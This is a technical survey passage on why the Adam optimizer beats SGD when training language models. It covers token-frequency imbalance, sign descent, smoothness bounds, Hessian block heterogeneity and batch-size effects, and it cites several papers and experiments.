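Under this formula, the 168 most common tokens make up half of the text. The other 49,832 make up the other half, though each accounts for at most about 0.05%. These rarer tokens contribute more than half of the loss because they are harder to predict. A model that had learned only the token frequencies would have a loss of −ln π on each token, which is 2.4 for the most common token and 11.6 for the one at rank 10,000. Its average loss would be about 7.6, and 69% of that would come from the 49,832 rarer tokens.

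Not every imbalance has this effect. If a classifier has two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1 and never learns the small one, it fails on only 1% of the examples.

### One parabola per word

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a toy loss. Each word k has its own parameter wₖ and its own parabola, weighted by the word's frequency πₖ:

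f(w) = ½ Σ πₖ wₖ²

The gradient for word k is πₖwₖ, so one step of gradient descent gives

wₖ ← wₖ − η πₖ wₖ = (1 − ηπₖ) wₖ

With a learning rate of η = 1, the error on a word of frequency 0.5 halves in one step. For a word of frequency 0.0005, 99.95% of the error remains after each step, so halving it takes about 1,400 steps. Raising the learning rate helps only a little, because the frequent word's error grows once η exceeds 4, and just below 4 the rare word's error still takes about 350 steps to halve.

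Sign descent ignores constant positive factors such as πₖ, as does Adam with ε = 0:

wₖ ← wₖ − η sign(πₖ wₖ) = wₖ − η sign(wₖ)

If both words start at an error of 1 and η is 0.01, both errors halve in 50 steps. Near the minimum, though, sign descent keeps jumping back and forth by η unless the learning rate falls.

### The loss split by word frequency

Kunstner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in batches of about 524,000 tokens, with a constant learning rate tuned for each optimizer. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency and split it into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text. By the formula above, the first group holds one or two tokens and the last holds about 34,000.

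Adam lowered the loss of all ten groups. SGD lowered it for the frequent groups but made little or no progress on the rare ones, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. Loss on rare tokens can rise while the average loss falls. An untrained model gives every token the same probability, so its loss is 10.8 on each. Learning the token frequencies lowers the average but raises the loss on every token beyond about rank 4,400, to above 12 for the rarest group. SGD's result is therefore what one would expect from a model that had learned little about the rarest tokens except that they are rare.

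The validation loss showed the same split. The pattern also appeared in a small transformer trained on its whole dataset at every step, so it isn't caused by small batches missing rare words. It persisted when Kunstner and colleagues trained only the output layer.

These results alone don't show that frequency is the cause, because rare words might be hard to learn for other reasons, such as their meaning or the contexts they occur in.

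### Images with the imbalance of text

To separate the effect of frequency from that of language, Kunstner and colleagues made image datasets imbalanced. They started with MNIST, which has about 5,000 images of each of the ten handwritten digits, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each by copying images and putting a small barcode in the corner. Half of the data then belonged to the ten original classes and half to the new ones. On a small convolutional network, full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. Both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps when trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally common, so the barcodes themselves did not cause the difficulty.

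They also made two sets of about 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One set had ten images per class, and the other had 1,300/k images of the kth class. ResNet-18 trained about equally well with SGD and Adam on the balanced set, but SGD did worse than Adam on the imbalanced one. The results were the same for a vision transformer.

The simplest reproduction used a linear classifier with 4,095 classes, random inputs and labels unrelated to the inputs. The model could only memorize the data, and it had enough parameters to do so. Gradient descent was still slower than Adam on the rare classes, so the effect doesn't require attention, depth or word meaning.

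Kunstner and colleagues also tested which part of Adam helps. Sign descent performed nearly as well as Adam, as it had in the earlier full-batch runs. Momentum and normalizing the gradient's length helped the rare classes less.

### When gradient size tracks curvature

A gradient's size usually says little about the curvature, but in the output layer word frequency can make the two line up.

At a single text position, let x be the vector that enters this layer, pₖ the probability that the model gives token k, and yₖ equal to 1 if k comes next and 0 otherwise. For token k's row of weights,

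gradient = (pₖ − yₖ) x

Hessian = pₖ (1 − pₖ) x xᵀ

Before training, every token has the same probability, so all rows have the same curvature. Suppose the model then learns to give token k a probability p where it is the right answer and close to zero elsewhere. The positions where k comes next now dominate both averages, and they make up a share πₖ of the text:

gradient ≈ −(1 − p) πₖ × (average x over those positions)

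Hessian ≈ p (1 − p) πₖ × (average x xᵀ over those positions)

The gradient and the curvature for a token's row are both proportional to the token's frequency, πₖ. Suppose p is 0.5, x is always the same unit vector, and two tokens have frequencies of 0.05 and 0.0005. Their gradients have lengths of 0.025 and 0.00025, and their curvatures along x are 0.0125 and 0.000125. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so it moves both rows by 2. SGD moves the rare token's row only 1/100 as far as the frequent token's row. Adam, like Newton's method, moves both rows about equally.

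Kunstner and colleagues observed this correlation along Adam's path on the linear classifier. Milligan's (2025) thesis, *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?*, which extends their paper, also found it in the output layer of GPT-2. The correlation is not a general property of the loss, since it was absent at the start of training and became negative when Kunstner and colleagues flipped the sign of all the weights along Adam's path. The derivation also needs tokens that are much more common than 1 divided by the vocabulary size. Kunstner and colleagues show that the share of text covered by such tokens approaches 100% as the vocabulary grows, but slowly. With 50,000 tokens, the cutoff in their proof falls at rank 427, and the tokens more common than that cover only 58% of the text.

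### The reweighting test

If low frequency slows SGD down, counting rare words more heavily in the loss should speed SGD up. In the toy model, multiplying each word's loss by 1/√π reduces the ratio between the two words' weights from 1,000 to about 32. At the learning rate that removes the frequent word's error in one step, the rare word's error halves in about 22 steps instead of 690.

Kunstner and colleagues tested this reweighting on a small transformer, the linear classifier, the barcoded digits and the imbalanced ImageNet subset. SGD with weights of 1/√π reached a lower unweighted loss than plain SGD on all four, though with some spikes on the digits. Full weights of 1/π did better on the linear classifier and the digits but could do worse on the transformer and ImageNet, probably because the weighted training objective was too far from the unweighted loss. Reweighting did not improve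 Adam, as expected if Adam already corrects for the imbalance. This is the most direct evidence that frequency causes SGD's difficulties, but the only language model tested had two layers.

### What Kunstner and colleagues do not claim

Class imbalance may not be the only reason for Adam's advantage, and it doesn't always slow gradient descent. If the inputs of all examples are nearly perpendicular, the model learns each example separately, at a speed that doesn't depend on its class. In an experiment with a linear model, the slowdown disappeared with random inputs centred on zero and returned with inputs centred on 1. The vectors inside a transformer tend to point in similar directions, so language models are probably closer to the slow case.

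On a small linear problem, gradient descent also eventually fitted every class, but the loss on the rarest classes took more than 1,000 steps to fall below its starting value.

Kunstner and colleagues also analyse an idealized classifier in which each class has its own input direction and training is continuous. They prove that under gradient descent, the loss of class k falls roughly as 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the frequency of the class and t is the training time, so a word that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times longer to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the rate does not depend on πₖ. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent, because the inputs lie along the coordinate axes.

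### How the cost grows with the vocabulary

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how many steps each method needs as the vocabulary grows. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone, using a table with one row per current token and one column per next token, with squared error as the loss. The curvature along row k equals the frequency of token k, so this is the toy loss with d parameters per word, where d is the vocabulary size. They assume that the next-token probabilities after any given token also follow Zipf's law once sorted.

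Gradient descent with the learning rate 1/π₁ shrinks the errors in row k by a factor of 1 − 1/k per step. After t steps it has learned the rows up to about rank 2t, and the excess loss that remains is roughly the share of text that comes from rarer tokens:

remaining fraction ≈ 1 − ln(2t) / ln d

With a vocabulary of d tokens, reducing the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value therefore takes about ½ d^(1−ε) steps. For 10,000 tokens, every tenfold increase in steps removes another quarter of the initial excess, because under Zipf's law each tenfold range of ranks covers about the same amount of text.

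Sign descent moves all parameters at the same speed, so those with less distance to travel tend to overshoot their targets. If the largest parameter has to travel a distance δ in T steps, the step size η must be about δ/T. Most of the other d parameters in the row arrive much earlier and then oscillate around their targets with an error of about η/2 each. Together they add about d(η/2)² to the squared error, which is a fraction d/(4T²) of δ². T therefore has to grow as √d to keep that fraction fixed as the vocabulary grows.

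These are the numbers of steps that the two formulas give for removing 90% of the excess loss:

| Vocabulary | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 37 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 16,000 | 370 | 43 |

Kunstner gives a speedup of 100 times for 10,000 tokens in his slides. That figure is the ratio of d to √d, where d is the number of tokens, and it leaves out the constants and the target accuracy.

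On real word counts for 32,000 tokens from a web-text dataset, both loss curves were close to the theory, and the number of steps grew with vocabulary size at about the predicted rates.

Sign descent's advantage depends on how quickly word frequencies fall. If they fell as 1/k² instead of 1/k, rare words would make up so little of the text that gradient descent would not need to fit them. Its number of steps would not grow with the vocabulary size d, while sign descent's would still grow as √d. Even under Zipf's law, gradient descent scales better than sign descent if removing less than half of the excess loss is enough. The analysis covers full-batch training without momentum, and momentum might well dampen the overshooting that limits sign descent.

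### A model that learns only word frequencies

In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) compared sign descent with SGD while simplifying a one-layer transformer trained on newspaper text. They first froze everything except the output layer, then deleted attention, and finally gave every token the same embedding, so the model could learn only how common each token is. They kept the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, throughout. Sign descent outperformed SGD at every stage, and also when they removed minibatch noise.

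This leaves one score θₖ per token. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities q = softmax(θ) are from the true frequencies π, and its gradient with respect to θₖ is qₖ − πₖ. Both terms are tiny for a rare token. In a vocabulary of 10,000, the token at rank 5,000 is twice as common as the one at rank 10,000, so its score has to end up ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher. Their frequencies differ by only 0.00001, so with a learning rate of 2 the gap between their scores grows by at most 0.00002 per step. Gradient descent therefore needs at least 34,000 steps to reach a gap of 0.69.

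Yadav and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound. For a small target loss ε, the number of steps that gradient descent needs grows at least as fast as

d^(1−Aε) ln d / η

where A is a constant. Raising η doesn't rescue it, because gradient descent becomes unstable near the minimum once η exceeds roughly ln d. Sign descent's loss after T steps is at most

(ln d)² ln T / (4T)

With d = 10,000 tokens, this guarantees a loss of 0.1 after about 1,600 steps. The paper's best guarantee for gradient descent, d/(4T) after T steps, takes 25,000 steps to reach the same loss. The difference comes from how far the scores have to move. The largest change in any one score is only ½ ln d, or 4.6, while the Euclidean length of all the changes together grows as √d.

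The case against normalized gradient descent is less complete. The abstract of an earlier version, *Provable Benefit of Sign Descent*, describes sign descent as provably faster than normalized gradient descent. The revision has only an upper bound for normalized gradient descent and leaves a matching lower bound open, so the method could be faster than this bound guarantees.

Sign descent also needs large batches here, because small batches miss most of the rare tokens. With a 10,000-token vocabulary, it did worse than SGD at 64 and 1,024 tokens per batch but better at 32,768.

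Adam also beat gradient descent on this model, but Yadav and colleagues show that existing theory can't explain why. The theory predicts an advantage for Adam on separate parabolas like those of the toy model, but once the softmax ties the scores together, its bound for Adam is no better than its bound for gradient descent.

### Is imbalance enough to cause a gap?

Class imbalance is often enough to produce a gap between Adam and SGD. In the digit, ImageNet and linear experiments, the imbalance was the main thing that changed, and a gap appeared or widened. But imbalance doesn't always produce a gap, as the linear classifier with perpendicular inputs shows. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the imbalanced ImageNet experiment with a more modern vision transformer and norm clipping, the gap nearly vanished. Imbalance can therefore make training harder for SGD, but good architecture and clipping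 can sometimes remove the difficulty.

### Can a gap arise without it?

Adam can outperform SGD even when there are no rare tokens. Zhang and colleagues found a gap between the two on DNA sequences with five symbols of nearly equal frequency, and on a molecular task that has no classes.

Inputs can also be imbalanced. Milligan trained graph neural networks, which classify items in a network such as products that people buy together, on benchmarks with balanced classes. Adam still did much better than gradient descent, even on a linear model. The inputs in these benchmarks are often word counts, so most input features are rare. Rescaling each feature to a similar size made both methods much faster, while the usual preprocessing, which rescales each item instead, widened the gap between them. Balanced labels therefore don't rule out a frequency problem, but it is hard to see what would cause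 one in the DNA data.

### How much of the gap in language models does it explain?

This claim is the hardest to test, because making all words equally frequent in real text would change the task. Splitting the loss by word frequency shows where SGD's loss is high in a realistic model, and the reweighting test shows that correcting for frequency helps in a small model. Neither test measures how much of the gap between Adam and SGD comes from word frequency.

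Experiments that use Adam for only part of a model give some evidence of how much token frequency matters. Zhang and colleagues closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam by using Adam for the output layer, and 33% by using it for the embeddings alone. These are the two layers with a separate row for each token, and the embedding of a rare token gets almost no gradient under SGD. The two effects overlap, so the percentages can't be added. Each is also better read as an upper limit on the role of frequency in that layer, because Adam corrects any imbalance there, whatever its cause. Per-token clipping of the output layer helped SGD reach much higher learning rates, which also suggests that token frequency matters.

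However, SGD can match Adam on the same kind of text when batches are small, even though the word frequencies are just as unequal. Word frequency therefore can't determine the size of the gap between them by itself, but it probably accounts for a large part of it at the batch sizes language-model engineers use, mostly through the output layer.

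## Unequal curvature across parameters and layers

Word frequency can't be the only cause of the gap between Adam and SGD, since Adam also beats SGD on DNA sequences. A broader explanation is that the loss curves much more sharply along some parameters than along others. Word frequency creates such differences in the output layer, but a network's architecture can create them too. SGD applies one learning rate to all parameters, and the sharpest direction limits how large that rate can be.

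### Two smoothness constants

A smoothness constant limits how far the loss can rise above the straight line that the gradient predicts. Its value depends on how one measures the length of a step. Take a step d from a point x with gradient g, and write g·d for g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …. The constant L2 (no relation to the L2 penalty) is the smallest number for which

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + g·d + (L2/2) (d₁² + d₂² + …)

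for every x and d. L∞ uses the largest coordinate change instead of the sum of squares:

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + g·d + (L∞/2) (max |dᵢ|)²

The full definitions also limit how far the loss can drop below the line, but the argument here doesn't need that half.

Each constant gives a guaranteed decrease in one step. Gradient descent takes d = −ηg, so the L2 inequality guarantees a decrease of at least (η − L2 η²/2) ‖g‖². The best learning rate is η = 1/L2, which gives

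‖g‖² / (2 L2)

Sign descent moves every coordinate by η. Write ‖g‖₁ for the sum of the absolute gradients, |g₁| + |g₂| + …. The L∞ inequality guarantees a decrease of at least η‖g‖₁ − L∞ η²/2, and with η = ‖g‖₁/L∞ this becomes

‖g‖₁² / (2 L∞)

With n parameters, ‖g‖₁² is between 1 and n times ‖g‖². It equals ‖g‖² when only one coordinate of the gradient is nonzero and n‖g‖² when all coordinates have the same magnitude. L∞ is also between 1 and n times L2. Sign descent therefore has the better guarantee when the gradient is spread over many coordinates and the curvature is concentrated in a few.

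### An example with 1,000 coordinates

Take a loss made of 1,000 separate parabolas with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000:

f(w) = ½ Σ wₖ² / k

L2 is the largest curvature, which is 1. If no coordinate moves by more than δ, the curvature adds at most ½δ²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) to the loss, so L∞ is the sum of the curvatures, about 7.5. The guaranteed decreases depend on the gradient:

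| Gradient | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Sign descent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 entries equal 1 | 500 | 66,800 | 134 times better |
| Entries 1, 1/2, 1/3, … (every parameter is 1 away from its minimum) | 0.82 | 3.74 | 4.6 times better |
| One entry equals 1, the rest 0 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 7.5 times worse |

In the middle row, the whole loss is 3.74, so sign descent reaches the minimum in one step. Eight equal gradients among 1,000 are enough to give sign descent the better guarantee. But if all the curvatures were 1, L∞ would be 1,000, and sign descent's guarantee could never be better than gradient descent's.

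When all the gradients are equal, the two methods move in the same direction, so the factor of 134 comes entirely from the length of the step. Gradient descent with η = 1/L2 moves each coordinate by 1, as if every coordinate were as sharp as the sharpest. Sign descent moves each by about 134. (The guarantee for gradient descent is pessimistic here. The actual decrease is 996, which makes the true ratio 67.)

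With the same learning rate of 134, gradient descent would take the same first step as sign descent. That step moves the sharpest parameter from 1 to about −133, where its gradient is also −133. The next step of gradient descent moves it to about 17,600, whereas sign descent returns it to 1. Unequal curvature is one reason SGD diverges at learning rates that most of the parameters could use.

### Why SGD is already optimal under the classical assumptions

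The classical theory assumes that L2 is finite and that minibatch gradients are unbiased with bounded variance. Under these assumptions, every method that uses only noisy gradients needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to reduce the gradient norm to ε on the hardest losses. SGD achieves this rate, so no proof from these assumptions alone can give Adam a better worst-case rate. Adam may be faster on particular losses, but L2 does not measure which coordinates are sharp, and the worst case includes losses on which Adam's separate scales do not help.

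Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, replaced the L2 smoothness assumption with a slightly stronger version of L∞ smoothness. For each parameter i, a constant Hᵢ bounds how much its gradient can change relative to the largest change in any parameter. They measured progress by the L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁, and assumed a separate noise bound for each parameter. For Adam without momentum, they proved that ‖g‖₁ falls as 1/√T over T steps with exact gradients, and as ((log T)/T)^¼ with noisy ones.

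The improvement over the classical theory is in the constant, and the exponents are no better. With exact gradients, the bound on the number of steps is proportional to H₁ + H₂ + … for Adam and to n times L2 for AdaSGD, which is Adam with one denominator shared by all parameters. In the 1,000-coordinate example these numbers are 7.5 and 1,000, which gives the factor of 134 again. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that AdaSGD is slower. Adam's bound also gets worse with momentum, although momentum helps in practice.

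Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, supplied the missing lower bound for SGD. They assume a finite L∞, limit the noise in coordinate i to a standard deviation of σᵢ, and also measure progress by ‖g‖₁. Let Δ be the distance from the starting loss to the lowest possible one, and let S = σ₁ + σ₂ + …. Leaving out fixed numerical factors, the samples needed to bring ‖g‖₁ down to ε are:

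| Method | Term without noise | Term from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent, enough in every case | L∞ Δ / ε² | S² L∞ Δ / ε⁴ |
| SGD, at least this many in the worst case | n L∞ Δ / ε² | χ S² L∞ Δ / ε⁴ |

The factor χ measures how concentrated the noise is:

χ = n (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / S²

It is 1 when all coordinates are equally noisy and n when only one is noisy. For 1,000 coordinates with noise of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is about 29.

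The one-step guarantees explain the n in the noiseless term. L2 can be as large as L∞ if a single coordinate has all the curvature, and ‖g‖² can be as small as ‖g‖₁²/n. When both happen, gradient descent's guaranteed decrease is ‖g‖₁²/(2n L∞), which is n times smaller than sign descent's. The lower bound proves that SGD with a fixed learning rate and no momentum cannot avoid this slowdown in the worst case, but not that a transformer's loss resembles the worst case. Measuring progress by ‖g‖₁ also favours sign descent.

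The classical assumption of bounded variance excludes noise that grows with the gradient. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, proves that with such noise Adam converges to the neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient if β2 is large enough, but can diverge if β2 is small. The counterexample uses minibatches with unequal curvature. For example, suppose three minibatches have losses 3x²/2, −x²/2 and −x²/2. Their average, x²/6, has its minimum at zero, but sign descent moves away from zero on two batches out of three. A large β2 protects Adam here, as it does with skewed gradients.

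The β2 that Adam needs rises with the number of minibatches in the dataset, so smaller batches need a larger β2. Language-model experiments are consistent with this. When the batch size is multiplied by r, one rule of thumb is to replace β2 with β2^r, so cutting the batch to a quarter changes β2 from 0.95 to 0.987. The result about β2 helps explain when Adam is safe to use, but Zhang points out that it doesn't explain why Adam beats SGD.

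### Measuring L∞ in real networks

Xie and colleagues estimated the constants in their bounds from the Hessian. For Adam, they summed the absolute values of the Hessian's entries, and for AdaSGD they multiplied the largest curvature by the number of parameters. They also ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates, which changes the sum of absolute entries but not the largest curvature. The estimates below come from the last checkpoint of each optimizer's own run.

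| Network | Adam | AdaSGD | Adam in rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 2.35 | 4.24 | 14.4 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.0036 | 1.54 | 0.99 |

On both networks, the optimizer with the smaller constant trained faster, but the constants don't predict which networks need Adam. AdaSGD's constant was 1.8 times Adam's on the language model and about 430 times Adam's on the convolutional network, the kind that SGD usually trains well. Xie and colleagues reply that they deliberately limited ResNet-18 to 20 passes over the data to compare speed, and that every optimizer fits the training set with a longer budget. That is a fair defence of the speed comparison, but it doesn't explain the size of the ratio. Each constant also comes from the end of that optimizer's own run, so a low value may be partly a result of training with Adam rather than a reason for its speed.

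The rotations are better evidence of cause, because they change only the coordinates. On a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters, Xie and colleagues rotated the coordinates by increasing amounts and retuned the learning rate each time. As the sum of the Hessian's absolute entries per parameter rose from 0.012 to 2.6, Adam's loss after 100 steps rose from 0.00002 to 0.00254. AdaSGD's loss was 0.00405 at every rotation. In theory, Adam should do worse than AdaSGD once the sum per parameter exceeds the largest curvature, which was 1. Without running averages, Adam fell behind somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6, roughly as predicted. With the usual averages, it stayed ahead at every rotation.

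On GPT-2, Adam in rotated coordinates trained more slowly than AdaSGD. Tripling the peak learning rate to 0.0018 improved ordinary Adam but made rotated Adam worse and caused AdaSGD's training to fail. This result partly answers the concern that the slowdowns Maes and colleagues found under rotation might disappear with retuning. It also agrees with the example of 1,000 parabolas, in which the method that suits the coordinates can take longer steps.

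Tao and colleagues measured the concentration of noise instead of the curvature. They trained the small convolutional network ResNet-20 and two transformer language models with SGD, and estimated χ at five stages of training. The language models had a higher χ than ResNet-20 at every stage, and sign descent reached a lower training loss than SGD only on the language models. This pattern fits their theorem, but the networks also differ in architecture, data and task, so we can't conclude from it that noise explains sign descent's advantage.

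### How the layers of a transformer differ

In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) first estimated the distribution of the eigenvalues of the whole model's Hessian. These eigenvalues are the curvatures along the Hessian's principal directions. The distributions looked much alike for convolutional networks and transformers, so the overall spread of curvature does not explain why SGD does well on convolutional networks and badly on transformers.

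They next split each model into blocks, such as the query matrix of one attention layer, and estimated the eigenvalue distribution of each block separately. Convolutional networks stack similar layers, and their blocks had similar distributions. Transformers combine embeddings, attention matrices and feed-forward layers, and their blocks differed greatly. To summarize this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues averaged the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how different two distributions are, over all pairs of blocks before training:

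| Model | Average distance between blocks |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG16 (convolutional) | about 0.1 |
| GPT-2, already pretrained | 18.8 |
| MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention | 34.9 |
| BERT | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | 83.2 |
| Vision transformer | 286.4 |

A Jensen-Shannon distance between true probability distributions can't exceed 1, so these numbers are on some other scale and only comparisons between them are meaningful. The gap between SGD and Adam grew with the distance. SGD lagged behind Adam even on MLP-Mixer, which has no attention layers. In the pretrained GPT-2, the blocks were more alike, and SGD reached a loss similar to Adam's during fine-tuning, although more slowly.

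This evidence is all correlation across a handful of models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that differences between blocks are at least one important cause of the gap. In a thesis, Zhang adds that it is still largely unknown why Adam has no advantage on convolutional networks, because nobody has checked whether their Hessians have the block structure that the explanation assumes.

### Changing the curvature directly

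*Why Transformers Need Adam* describes two experiments that deliberately vary the differences between blocks. In the first, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits and multiplied each layer by a constant. As they increased the constant to make the layers more unequal, retuning the learning rates each time, SGD's test accuracy fell steadily further behind Adam's. The experiment shows that unequal layers can cause a gap, but it doesn't separate the effects of gradients and curvature, because scaling a layer changes both.

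The second experiment holds more fixed. It uses quadratic losses with nine parameters and the same nine curvatures, arranged in three blocks in two different ways:

| Arrangement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4998, 4999, 5000 |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4998 | 2, 100, 4999 | 3, 101, 5000 |

Gradient descent is equally slow in both cases. The curvature of 5,000 limits its learning rate, so the error in the flattest direction shrinks by only 0.04% per step and takes about 1,700 steps to halve. If the blocks are unequal, a separate learning rate for each block helps enormously, because the curvatures within a block differ by a factor of at most 3 and a suitable rate at least halves every error at each step. If the blocks are similar, each contains both very flat and very sharp directions, so separate rates hardly help. Adam was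 much faster than gradient descent on the unequal blocks and about equally fast on the similar ones. Only the arrangement of the curvatures changed, so it must have caused the difference.

Their theorem covers a simplified Adam that has no momentum and keeps the denominators from its first gradient throughout. The number of steps grows with the ratio of largest to smallest curvature inside the worst block, multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting point. Gradient descent's step count grows with the same ratio over the whole Hessian. In simulations of the unequal blocks, the starting-point factor was at most 1,000 in two thirds of the trials, which gives Adam a fivefold advantage over gradient descent's ratio of 5,000. Adam's scales raised the curvature ratio inside the blocks by 7 to 19 times on average, so the benefit came entirely from the differences between blocks.

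Adam has no general advantage on quadratic losses. Zhang's thesis reports that Adam does worse than gradient descent when the Hessian is a dense random matrix, and that it improves steadily as the Hessian gets closer to diagonal.

### Large gradients in sharp layers

Unequal curvature hurts SGD most if the sharp parameters also have the largest gradients, because SGD then moves furthest in the directions where long steps are most likely to increase the loss. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (Tomihari and Sato, 2025) bounds the number of steps that gradient descent and sign descent need. Both bounds depend on a weighted average of the largest curvature in each parameter block. A block's weight is its share of the squared gradient for gradient descent and its share of the parameters for sign descent. The only other difference is that progress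 is measured by ‖g‖ for gradient descent and by ‖g‖₁ for sign descent.

Suppose that one block has a curvature of 100, holds 1% of the parameters and accounts for 90% of the squared gradient, and that the rest of the model has a curvature of 1. The averages are

gradient descent: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1

sign descent: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99

so the bound for gradient descent is 45 times larger. On RoBERTa, a pretrained relative of BERT, Tomihari and Sato found that blocks with larger gradients did tend to be sharper, and that a block's curvature was unrelated to its number of parameters. A correlation between gradient and curvature is natural near a minimum, where the gradient is roughly the curvature times the remaining distance.

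Directional sharpness, the curvature of the loss along an update's direction, applies the same idea to a single step. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, Pan and Li (2023) found that Adam's updates have lower directional sharpness than SGD's and attributed this to an effect like coordinate clipping. In the example of the 1,000 parabolas, if every parameter is at distance 1 from its minimum, the directional sharpness is 0.73 for gradient descent and 0.0075 for sign descent, because sign descent spreads its step over all the flat coordinates.

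Tomihari and Sato also fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task whose two answers are almost equally common. SGD's training loss fell much more slowly than Adam's, even after they tuned the learning rate, clipped the gradient and tried several schedules. Imbalanced answers can't explain this gap, although word frequencies in the input are still as unequal as in any text. SGD reached a loss similar to Adam's on another language task, and it trained a vision transformer and a convolutional network without difficulty.

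One source of unequal gradients is the position of layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Tomihari and Sato measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal gradients and close to 1 if one block has nearly all of the total. In randomly initialized models, the coefficient was 0.88 with normalization before each sublayer and 0.94 with normalization after it. They changed only the position, so the position caused this difference. Its effect on the Adam-SGD gap remains a conjecture, because they did not train the version with normalization first, which had no pretrained weights. GPT-2 puts normalization first and still has a large gap, which suggests that the position is at most a contributing factor.

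### The Hessian's drift towards blocks

Arguments that treat blocks of parameters separately assume that the parameters in different blocks don't interact much. Zhang's thesis examines this assumption. In a network with 500 inputs, one hidden layer of 8 neurons and 500 output classes, each layer's part of the Hessian was nearly block-diagonal from the start of training. Each block corresponded to one row of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights feeding one neuron. The part of the Hessian linking the two layers had a regular striped pattern at first, which faded during training. Transformers had similar blocks within each module, with one block per attention head for the query and key matrices.

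In a matrix multiplication, a neuron's output depends only on its own row of weights, so two rows in one layer interact only through later layers and the loss. Zhang and coauthors prove, for random weights and normally distributed inputs, that the ratio of the squared size of the interaction between rows to that within a row shrinks as 1/C in the hidden layer and 1/C² in the output layer, where C is the number of classes. For a language model, C is the vocabulary size, which is in the tens of thousands. The interaction between layers is proportional to how far the loss is from its minimum, so it weakens as training proceeds.

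Maes and colleagues found that small Hessian entries linking different layers can still add up. However, the thesis cites a 2025 comparison of second-order methods for language models in which ignoring all interactions between layers barely affected the final result.

Adam-mini keeps Adam's momentum but stores only one denominator per row, or per attention head for queries and keys, which removes at least 99.9% of Adam's denominators. Zhang reports that it performs as well as Adam, so Adam's scaling probably helps by treating rows and heads differently, and differences in scale within a row probably matter little. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 similarly apply Muon to each attention head separately.

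### Which layers need Adam's scaling

Zhao and colleagues used their layer-wise variant of Adam for the output and normalization layers and SGD for everything else, and lost little quality. Further experiments narrowed down why the output and normalization layers matter.

When only the output layer used the variant, the model did better than with SGD alone but became unstable at high SGD learning rates. The normalization layers caused the instability. Under the full variant, their effective learning rates were much lower than those of the other weights, so a rate that suited the large matrices was too high for them. Leaving the normalization weights untrained helped but did not match the full variant. Adapting the scales of only the output layer or only the normalization layers also fell short. When both were adaptive, the pattern held at 150, 300 and 600 million parameters.

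These hybrids have two learning rates to tune, and that extra freedom might explain their stability. To address this, Zhao and colleagues computed the variant's denominators from 1,000 batches before training and then froze them, except in the output and normalization layers. Every other layer trained with SGD at a fixed multiple of one shared learning rate. With the frozen denominators, the 150-million-parameter model did almost as well as with the full variant, and the 300-million-parameter model came close to Adam's best result.

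These interventions show that most of a transformer's weights need at most a fixed scale per layer, while the output and normalization layers need scales that adapt during training. They don't show that curvature is the reason, because the variant corrects for unequal gradients whatever their cause. The problem extends beyond rare words, since it also affects normalization weights, which have no separate row for each token. Each normalization weight multiplies one feature at every position in the text, which probably explains why these weights have such large gradients.

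## Batch size and a joint test of the explanations

Rare words, normalization layers and unequal curvature are properties of the text and the network, so they stay the same when the batch size changes. But on the same transformer and text, SGD can do almost as well as Adam with small batches and much worse with the batch sizes that engineers normally use for language models.

### SGD catches up at small batch sizes

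Most researchers who study the gap pick settings that make it large. Srećković and colleagues looked for settings in which SGD works. They trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens, in batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens. They tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers, clipped the gradient's norm at 1 and kept Adam's β2 at 0.95. The best runs were:

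| Tokens per batch | Steps | Adam perplexity | SGD perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 131,000 | 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 524,000 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

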